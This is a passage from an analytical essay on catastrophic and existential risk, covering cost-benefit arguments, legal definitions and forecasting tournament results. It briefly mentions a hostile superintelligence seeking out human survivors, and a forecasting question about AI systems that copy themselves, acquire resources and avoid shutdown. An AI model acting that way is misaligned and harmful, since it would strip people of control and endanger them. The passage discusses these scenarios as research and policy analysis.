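
A more serious weakness is that level 1 covers a wide range of events. By Beckstead's own figures, the 1918 flu killed 3–5% of the world's population. The same share today would be 240 to 400 million people, enough for a level 1 event, yet the flu does not seem to have endangered the progress of civilisation. The smaller level 1 events are the least likely to do permanent damage and presumably the most likely to happen. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the probability of the whole category by a chance of non-recovery that fits only a disaster killing half of humanity. Beckstead could fairly reply that there are very few historical cases. The Black Death killed perhaps 17–45% of everyone alive, but it came before the period of rapid progress that he fears losing.

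He quotes an opposing argument from Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser thinks humans are smart and adaptable enough to survive as a species through nuclear war, engineered viruses, a supervolcano and many asteroid impacts, if only because some people would be in bunkers with stores of food, water and medicine. But he argues that a hostile superintelligence could seek out the survivors and deal with them as threats to its goals. He therefore considers AI more likely than the other dangers to cause "a full-blown existential catastrophe", which is one reason he thinks it may be the most urgent of them.

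Muehlhauser's argument weakens the case for the dual focus less than it might seem to. If people nearly always survive the other disasters, most of the danger those disasters pose to the long-term future must come from failed recovery, which Beckstead wants planners to take seriously. People in a bunker can preserve the species without preserving science or free government. The argument matters more for deciding which danger to work on. Anyone who thinks hostile superintelligence accounts for most of the risk of extinction has good reason to spend most of their money on that danger. Beckstead makes an exception for AI, because he thinks it is the field where it is most plausible that extinction is about as likely as a lesser catastrophe, such as the use of powerful AI to disrupt relations between states.

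Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that anyone can separate the two kinds of disaster in advance. They point out that economists struggle to forecast GDP even a year ahead, and that it is still an open question whether one catastrophe could change the whole course of history. They would ask how much climate change, for example, adds to the likelihood of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses, rather than whether it is an existential risk. Their argument supports some kind of dual focus, but it does little to help a planner divide a fixed budget.

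### Counting only the people alive today

Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to catastrophes for the United States, and they cite the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) as a precedent. They think arguments like Bostrom's are a poor guide for democratic governments, because many voters do not believe it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. A government that did believe this would also go much too far, for instance by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would not keep it in office.

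Their own argument would work even if future generations did not matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, far more than the 10 million deaths that are enough for Bostrom and Cirkovic. To estimate the risk over the next hundred years, they mostly use figures from Ord: 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk over the century. Spread evenly, that is about 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

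Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation of the benefit has four steps:

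1. The world's population will stay below 9 billion for the decade, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion gives each person at least a 5/9 chance of dying. A reduction of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one life saved, at between about $7 million and $16.5 million. At $7 million each, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
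4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10, or $646 billion today.

The benefit is more than one and a half times the cost, and about 80% of the benefit ($517 billion) would go to Americans who are already alive. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, the Department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost.

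The estimates of the baseline risk are shaky. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics refer to existential catastrophe, which need not kill anyone, whereas the calculation needs the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people. It also assumes that any full-scale nuclear war would kill that many, although Shulman expects a less severe nuclear winter than some researchers do, with expected deaths still in the billions. On the other hand, the pandemic figure may be too low because it excludes disasters that kill billions but permit recovery. None of this changes the $646 billion, because the four steps do not use the baseline risk. It matters only for judging whether a reduction of 0.1 points is achievable.

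The case depends almost entirely on that reduction. If the risk for the decade is 1.85%, the programme has to remove about one-twentieth of it, though on the pessimistic assumptions it would still break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend the assumed reduction by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and asking whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They call this a low bar. It does seem low for vaccines and monitoring, but nobody has measured the effect.

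The evidence is firmer for the pandemic measures, which make up most of the programme's budget. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. If pandemics that bad happen about once a century, the annual risk is 1%, and reducing it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. The risk of another pandemic like COVID-19, which killed a tiny fraction of humanity, is therefore enough to justify them.

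As on a person-affecting view, extinction has no special status in cost-benefit analysis, so killing all 9 billion people counts as at most 1.8 times as bad as killing 5 billion. Shulman and Thornley nevertheless claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on the overwhelming importance of future generations. They argue that the best ways to reduce this risk, such as AI safety research and defences against engineered pathogens, already pass a cost-benefit test.

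Further spending would also achieve less and less, partly because precautions overlap. In their illustration, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than a thousand people this decade and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability and a monitoring network would halve the second, so either alone would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. If the network already exists, safer research would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a point.

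The two policies still differ in some ways. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5% but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%, so a government counting present lives would give nuclear war a higher priority than one concerned mainly with the distant future. The clearest difference is over refuges, which would save hardly anyone now alive, though a few thousand people in a well-stocked shelter might allow humanity to recover rather than go extinct. Shulman and Thornley would justify funding refuges by counting what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects.

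The claim that one policy would do "almost as much" as the other is still an opinion about the shape of a curve. Shulman and Thornley illustrate the overlap between the two policies with a graph they describe as provisional and not to scale, and they do not estimate how much existential risk either policy would remove. The claim is most convincing today, while governments spend so little on these dangers that the cheap and effective measures remain unfunded. It would be harder to defend once governments had funded those measures.

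### What governments might do in the name of survival

Emergency powers are easier to justify when the threat is bigger, and no threat is bigger than extinction. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would use it as an excuse to increase their own power, a response to danger that the two call the "Stomp Reflex". They cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the role of emergency rule in the fall of the Weimar Republic. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This correlation is weak evidence that emergency powers do harm, since leaders may use more of them when a disaster is going badly in ways that the severity measure misses.

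Cremer and Kemp treat nuclear weapons as the closest precedent for an extinction threat. The possibility of sudden war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack, and its armed forces and intelligence agencies became far more secretive. They conclude that the country became less democratic without necessarily becoming safer.

Cremer and Kemp also find support for extreme measures among scholars of existential risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asked how civilisation could survive the discovery of a technology that would destroy it by default, such as an easily made weapon of mass destruction. One of his answers was worldwide surveillance, in which every citizen might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials watching the feeds could send police or drones. He said that in some scenarios the system would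 have to exist before the technology did. Cremer and Kemp think an aspiring dictator could make good use of the idea, though they do not accuse Bostrom of wanting a dictatorship. They would put such proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens, and they doubt that any diverse group would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia.

This is a good argument for democratic control of catastrophe policy, but a weaker one for planning around lesser catastrophes. The attacks that led to the Patriot Act killed about 3,000 people, so governments will evidently adopt emergency powers without the prospect of extinction. Bostrom's surveillance proposal also covered technologies that could devastate civilisation without killing everyone. The more distinctive danger is that counting future lives can make almost any sacrifice look worthwhile. Cremer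 and Kemp direct most of their criticism at that reasoning, and they accept that most people would agree to avoid extinction itself. Shulman and Thornley worry similarly about how people who care most about the distant future would use unaccountable power, and want them to commit publicly to policies that the present generation would support.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

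Another political complaint is that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm people are already suffering. The debate has mostly concerned AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment in public life, discusses an editorial in *Nature* that called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and more attention to present risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into causal steps and questions each of them. For example, critics have to show that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment, and that the hype then drew effort away from current harms.

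Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI diverts people's concern from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

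Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 points. In the second, participants who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such effect. In every group of that experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

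These results count against the idea that frightening headlines make people forget about discrimination or job losses. They are less informative about politics, because a participant can rate every danger highly, but a minister or foundation with limited time or money has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The participants also read only five headlines, whereas people who follow the news have seen such stories for years. And the experiments compared extinction with bias, misinformation and unemployment, so they did not test whether talk of extinction makes people neglect a pandemic that could kill hundreds of millions. That comparison would be more relevant to the choice between Beckstead's two strategies.

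Talk of extinction may instead fail to move people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk from AI have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the danger to their own lives. They report that concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for organisations that specialise in advocacy and communications, so they know the practical problem well but also have an interest in the answer. Even if they are right about what persuades people, the more persuasive danger is not necessarily the greater one.

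### The outcomes named in law

Congress wrote its own definitions in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill and which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is narrower than the definitions of Bostrom and Ord because it leaves out permanent collapse and permanent tyranny. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", but sets no numerical threshold. A third, lesser category, the "catastrophic incident", covers disasters that cause extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area, as a single severe hurricane might.

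California set a lower and much more precise threshold in SB 53 (2025), a law for developers of the most advanced AI models. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in one of several specified ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The casualty threshold is 1/200 of the 10,000 deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic were sure would be too few for a global catastrophe.

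| Term | Outcome required |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| Catastrophic incident, U.S. Code | Extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area |
| Global catastrophic risk, U.S. Code | Significant harm or setback to civilisation worldwide |
| Level 1 event, Beckstead | Hundreds of millions of deaths |
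| Global catastrophe, Shulman and Thornley | At least 5 billion deaths |
| Existential risk, U.S. Code | Human extinction |

A low threshold does not show that legislators care more about small disasters than about extinction. An AI incident that killed a billion people would also pass a threshold of 50 deaths, and a law that applied only to extinction could never be enforced, because nobody would be left to enforce it. Low thresholds also let regulators learn from events that actually happen. The word "catastrophic" in a statute is almost no evidence of whether legislators had human extinction in mind.

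The federal Act also gives officials different duties for different outcomes. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress every ten years on global catastrophic and existential risk, with expert estimates for the next 30 years and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten. The practical planning is for catastrophic incidents, for which officials must prepare a strategy to provide food, water, shelter and medical care. The strategy must assume that several kinds of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much. It still assumes that there are survivors and a federal government able to organise help for them.

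## What forecasters predict for catastrophe and for extinction

Beckstead's case for preparing for both kinds of disaster depends on how much more likely a lesser catastrophe is than extinction, but he gave no numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge forecasts, asked 169 people for both probabilities. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and used the thresholds described earlier (10% of humanity dead within five years for a catastrophe, fewer than 5,000 survivors for extinction).

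### How the tournament worked

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. (Rose Hadshar's post on the AI results reverses the two numbers, apparently by mistake.) The superforecasters had either earned the label in an earlier study or done best in later tournaments run by the company Good Judgment. The institute found its experts by advertising and by approaching university departments and organisations that work on existential risk, so the experts were probably more worried than most people in their fields. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk, warns against treating the 14 biorisk experts as representative. Eight were graduate students and one was a professor.

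The tournament had four stages. Forecasters first worked alone, giving probabilities and their reasons. Later they joined teams, debated one another's forecasts, and compiled a shared document with the strongest arguments for the team's median and for higher and lower figures. They could revise their forecasts until 31 October. The institute offered money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy, because it wanted to see whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds.

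The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, and no one would be left to collect a prize for predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators are hard to find. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 5% but expect the median superforecaster to answer 1%. When the tournament closed, the organisers could compare that 1% with the superforecasters' actual median and reward whoever came closest.

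Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for knowing other people's opinions, which helps only if those who do this well also judge the risks well. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also more accurate over short periods, but whether this holds over long periods is unclear. The best scorers gave lower estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters, and the top fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

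That may be only a weak reason to trust the lower figures, because the top fifth of AI experts was just five people. Superforecasters also scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; they were about as good as the experts at predicting experts. They are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have known what their friends would say.

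### What the two groups predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The median expert gave 20% and 6%. The table shows the superforecasters' medians for three dates, and AI and nuclear experts' medians for the danger in their own field.

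| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2050 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
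| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Non-human causes such as asteroids, superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% |

The institute asked about the worst pandemics in separate surveys, not in the main tournament, because it feared that written arguments about them might give somebody dangerous ideas. Superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance that disease would cause a catastrophe by 2100 (1% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones) and a 0.012% chance that it would cause extinction. The seven biorisk experts who answered the final survey put the chance of extinction at 1.01%, more than 80 times as high.

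Both groups thought a lesser catastrophe much more likely than extinction. Nearly every route to extinction would first kill 10% of humanity, so dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives roughly the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction. This is about one in nine for superforecasters and three in ten for experts. The experts' figure for catastrophe was roughly twice the superforecasters', but their figure for extinction was six times as high. The two groups therefore disagreed at least as much about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction as about whether one would happen.

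The ratio also varies widely by cause. The superforecasters' figures imply that about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in 150 pandemic catastrophes and more than one in six AI catastrophes. The AI experts' figures imply one in four for AI. These ratios are rough, since the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on another. Still, they fit Beckstead's view that AI is the exception among the dangers, though both groups expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors.

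The tournament did not ask whether survivors of a catastrophe would rebuild, which could matter more for the long-term future than the probability of extinction. Superforecasters gave about 8% to a catastrophe that stops short of extinction. If more than one in eight of those catastrophes led to permanent collapse, failed recovery would be a bigger threat to humanity's potential than extinction. For nuclear weapons, the threshold is only about one in fifty. The forecasts in the table are therefore consistent with failed recovery being the main long-term danger from nuclear war.

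The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear weapons, disease and non-human causes add up to about 8% for catastrophe, close to the 9% they gave for all causes together. For extinction, they add up to less than 0.5%, about half of their median for all causes. Medians do not have to add up to the total, and the institute asked for the total separately. But some forecasters may have been allowing for technologies that nobody had named, as Bostrom did when he wrote that most of the risk may lie in speculative scenarios.

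AI experts and superforecasters also disagreed about how the risk of extinction from AI changes over time. The superforecasters' medians imply a hazard rate nearly five times higher after 2050 than between 2030 and 2050. The AI experts' medians imply a rate of about 0.05% a year before 2050 and about 0.04% afterwards. The two groups would therefore have disagreed about how urgent the problem was even if they had given the same total for 2100.

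These disagreements, including an eightfold one about extinction from AI, had little effect on where the forecasters would put extra resources. The institute asked them to divide another $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. When they had to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on catastrophes, the superforecasters ended up giving the most to nuclear risk, with AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at the time, even though they thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall.

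### How forecasters chose their numbers

Most teams started with a base rate, meaning how often something similar had happened before. This worked best for natural disease. Teams usually estimated that a pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every three centuries, an annual rate of 0.3% to 0.35%. Over the 78 years to 2100, that gives a probability of 20–24%. Most forecasters then lowered their estimates because medicine and public health had improved. The experts settled on 8% and the superforecasters on 4%, according to the blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the tournament on Astral Codex Ten. He thought both were reasonable readings of the historical data.

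The groups were even closer on a natural pandemic that kills 10% of humanity, which the experts gave a 0.85% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Williams notes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that this was the only biological danger that worried the experts slightly less than the superforecasters. Alexander observed that the groups tended to agree where there was a clear record and to disagree about things that had never happened.

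Forecasters disagreed about the base rate of nuclear catastrophe. Most said it was zero, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far less than 10% of humanity. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. Some of those who started from zero used the "rule of three", a statistical shortcut for events that have not yet occurred. For 77 years without an event, the rule gives an upper limit of 3/77, or about 3.9% a year, at 95% confidence. Compounded to 2100, that limit is about 95%, so it barely narrows the range of possible forecasts.

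Forecasters who gave higher figures tended to rely on near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. They had to decide which incidents counted and how likely each had been to end in war, and one team admitted that such adjustments would inevitably be very subjective. Another wrote that the choice of base rate alone could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. The medians of nuclear experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of two for catastrophe and seven for extinction. The institute thinks this is because they disagreed more about what a war would do to the climate than about whether it would happen. That is plausible, although only 13 nuclear experts answered.

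Forecasters had no comparable event to count for AI. Teams argued about whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive by 2100, whether people would give them control of important infrastructure, and whether the systems could reach the millions of people who live in remote places. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest probability that a superforecaster gave for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% therefore does not represent a consensus.

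### How much the numbers depend on who answers, and how

The institute also surveyed members of the public and found that the format of the question could affect their answers more than any of the arguments. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%. When another version asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was one in 30 million, which is more than a million times smaller.

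An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement, guessed that this would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect is so large that even if it were a thousand times smaller for them, it would still be enough to reduce the superforecasters' 1% to less than one in 100,000. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers do not know how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

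The choice of participants could also have pushed the figures up or down. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One reader of the announcement suggested that experts who agreed to spend months on such an odd project were more open than most to unorthodox ideas, and therefore to arguments that extinction is a serious risk. If so, a more typical group of specialists might have given forecasts closer to those of the superforecasters. Nobody has tested this, and the high dropout rate might only mean that the experts were busy.

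Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that their answers reflected general attitudes to danger as well as the evidence on each topic. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. They say it makes more sense if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, with little risk of embarrassment because the questions were about the distant future. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

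Participants described more ordinary obstacles. They had to argue with anonymous teammates in comment threads, often waited more than a week for a reply, and had dozens of questions to get through. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote on the website LessWrong that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, which is roughly what the institute's next study did.

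### What happens when the period and the outcome change

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22people who disagreed strongly about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, and were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

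They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This outcome was broader than extinction, which the tournament had used, because it included a collapse in which either world output stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below 1 million for at least a million years. It left out permanent tyranny, which Bostrom and Ord would both include. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and half of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, not because of anything a sceptic had told them.

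By the end, the groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so the tournament's rushed format does not seem to be the main reason people failed to converge. They also found no test that would soon resolve their disagreement. They looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Knowing the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. The sceptics put the chance of such a finding at only about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to about 1%.

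The groups' forecasts were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40% that at least one of several bad outcomes from AI would occur, and the sceptics gave 30%. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger concludes that both groups were worried about AI but disagreed strongly about when the danger would come.

However, the researchers had changed the outcome as well as the period. The thousand-year question covered extinction, a fall of at least half in the human population, and a drop in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. A sceptic who thought it very unlikely that AI would ever kill everyone could therefore give a low answer to the question about 2100 and a high answer to this one, for example because they expected people to survive but be miserable.

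If the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 reflected a constant hazard rate, the chance of the same outcome over a thousand years would be about 1.5%. Their actual answer was 30%, twenty times higher. The difference must come from the wider set of outcomes, from a belief that AI will be far more dangerous in later centuries, or from both. Their other answers suggest that they expected events to move slowly. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. But not everyone would consider that displacement bad, so these dates don't show how much of the 30% was extinction. To measure the effect of the period alone, the researchers would have to compare answers about the same outcome by 2100 and over a thousand years.

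A follow-up survey after the 2022 tournament came closer to doing this. The institute asked 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters gave human extinction a median probability of 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts gave 6% and 7%. Extending the period by a century tripled the superforecasters' median but barely changed the experts', as we would expect if the experts thought most of the danger would come soon after the technology arrived.

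Hadshar also concludes from the same survey that assuming general AI would arrive by 2070 appears to have more than quadrupled these superforecasters' estimate of the risk. They had earlier given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. This comparison is less secure because the follow-up question, in the wording Hadshar gives, asked about human extinction without requiring AI to be the cause. The tournament's superforecasters had already given 1% for extinction from all causes by 2100, so the rise could partly reflect the broader question.

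In its surveys of machine learning researchers, AI Impacts combines different outcomes in a single question, asking for the chance that AI causes human "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who expects machines to take control and leave billions of people alive can give the same answer as one who expects everybody to die. In another question from its 2022 survey, respondents gave a median probability of 5% that advanced machine intelligence would turn out extremely badly, with human extinction as an example. This figure is not directly comparable with the 3% that AI experts in the tournament gave for extinction by 2100, because the two refer to different outcomes and only the 3% has an end date.

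### What later events showed

All of these forecasts are now several years old. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the adversarial collaboration took place soon after the release of GPT-4. Alexander reports that the institute went back to a few tournament forecasters in May 2023, and most did not want to change their answers.

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which came out that September, found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the average probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong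 in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here but worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster in either group was less accurate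 than a rule that predicts no change. The institute attributes this partly to the number of questions about rare events, which did not happen. The same rule would also be right about human extinction every year until extinction occurred.

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between that accuracy and participants' long-run forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate quarter. So although the superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, we cannot infer that the experts' 3% for extinction from AI is closer to the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The underestimate does weaken the case for preferring the superforecasters because of their record, at least on AI. More questions will resolve in 2030, including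 whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a standing panel to track expert opinion on AI. Its members may still disagree about the danger even if they come to agree about how fast AI is advancing. In 2023, the sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same probability that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 (90% and 88%), but their estimates of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 160.

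## Whether technology could kill everyone, at once or after a collapse

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed at least as much about whether a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone as about whether one would happen. The answer depends partly on physical facts: where people live, what could reach them there, and how few of them could keep the species going. It also depends on what survivors would do afterwards, but there is much less evidence about that.

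### What extinction requires

Humans live on every continent and in almost every climate, so they are unusually hard to wipe out. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) says that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone across these environments and leave any survivors unable to stay alive or have children. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time.

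The defence-in-depth model of Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divides humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention stops a disaster from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive if it does. Extinction happens only if all three fail, so its probability is a product:

P(extinction) = P(prevention fails) × P(response then fails) × P(resilience then fails).

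Suppose the three probabilities over a century are 20%, 25% and 2%, which are invented numbers. The chance of a global catastrophe is then 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%, and the chance of extinction is 2% of that, or 0.1%. Halving any of the three probabilities would halve the chance of extinction. But only better prevention or response would make a global catastrophe less likely, so someone worried mainly about lesser catastrophes has much less reason to spend money on the last layer.

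How well a place withstands a global catastrophe depends on the cause. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places would best withstand nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks, pandemics and several other dangers, found that no place on Earth is resilient against all of them, though Australia does well against the widest range. Isolation, home-grown food, good government and decentralised systems all help, but they can conflict. An isolated island, for example, may keep out a disease but then run short of spare parts. To avoid extinction, though, humanity only needs some place to withstand each disaster that happens, and it can be a different place each time.

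A few conceivable accidents would leave no refuge. Some physicists have asked whether a particle collider could create a black hole or a form of matter that converts everything it touches. Only prevention could protect humanity from such an accident. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that published estimates of the risk from one American collider ranged from 2 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000, and that cosmic rays regularly collide at much higher energies without destroying anything. He also thinks that technologies nobody has developed yet plausibly pose the greatest direct risk of extinction. He may be right, but nobody can check whether the harm from an unknown technology would reach every inhabited island, so the evidence has to come from technologies that people can describe.

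### Nuclear war

Nuclear blasts and fallout would kill people near or downwind of the targets. The larger danger to everyone else is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields rises into the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight for years, and harvests fail over much of the world.

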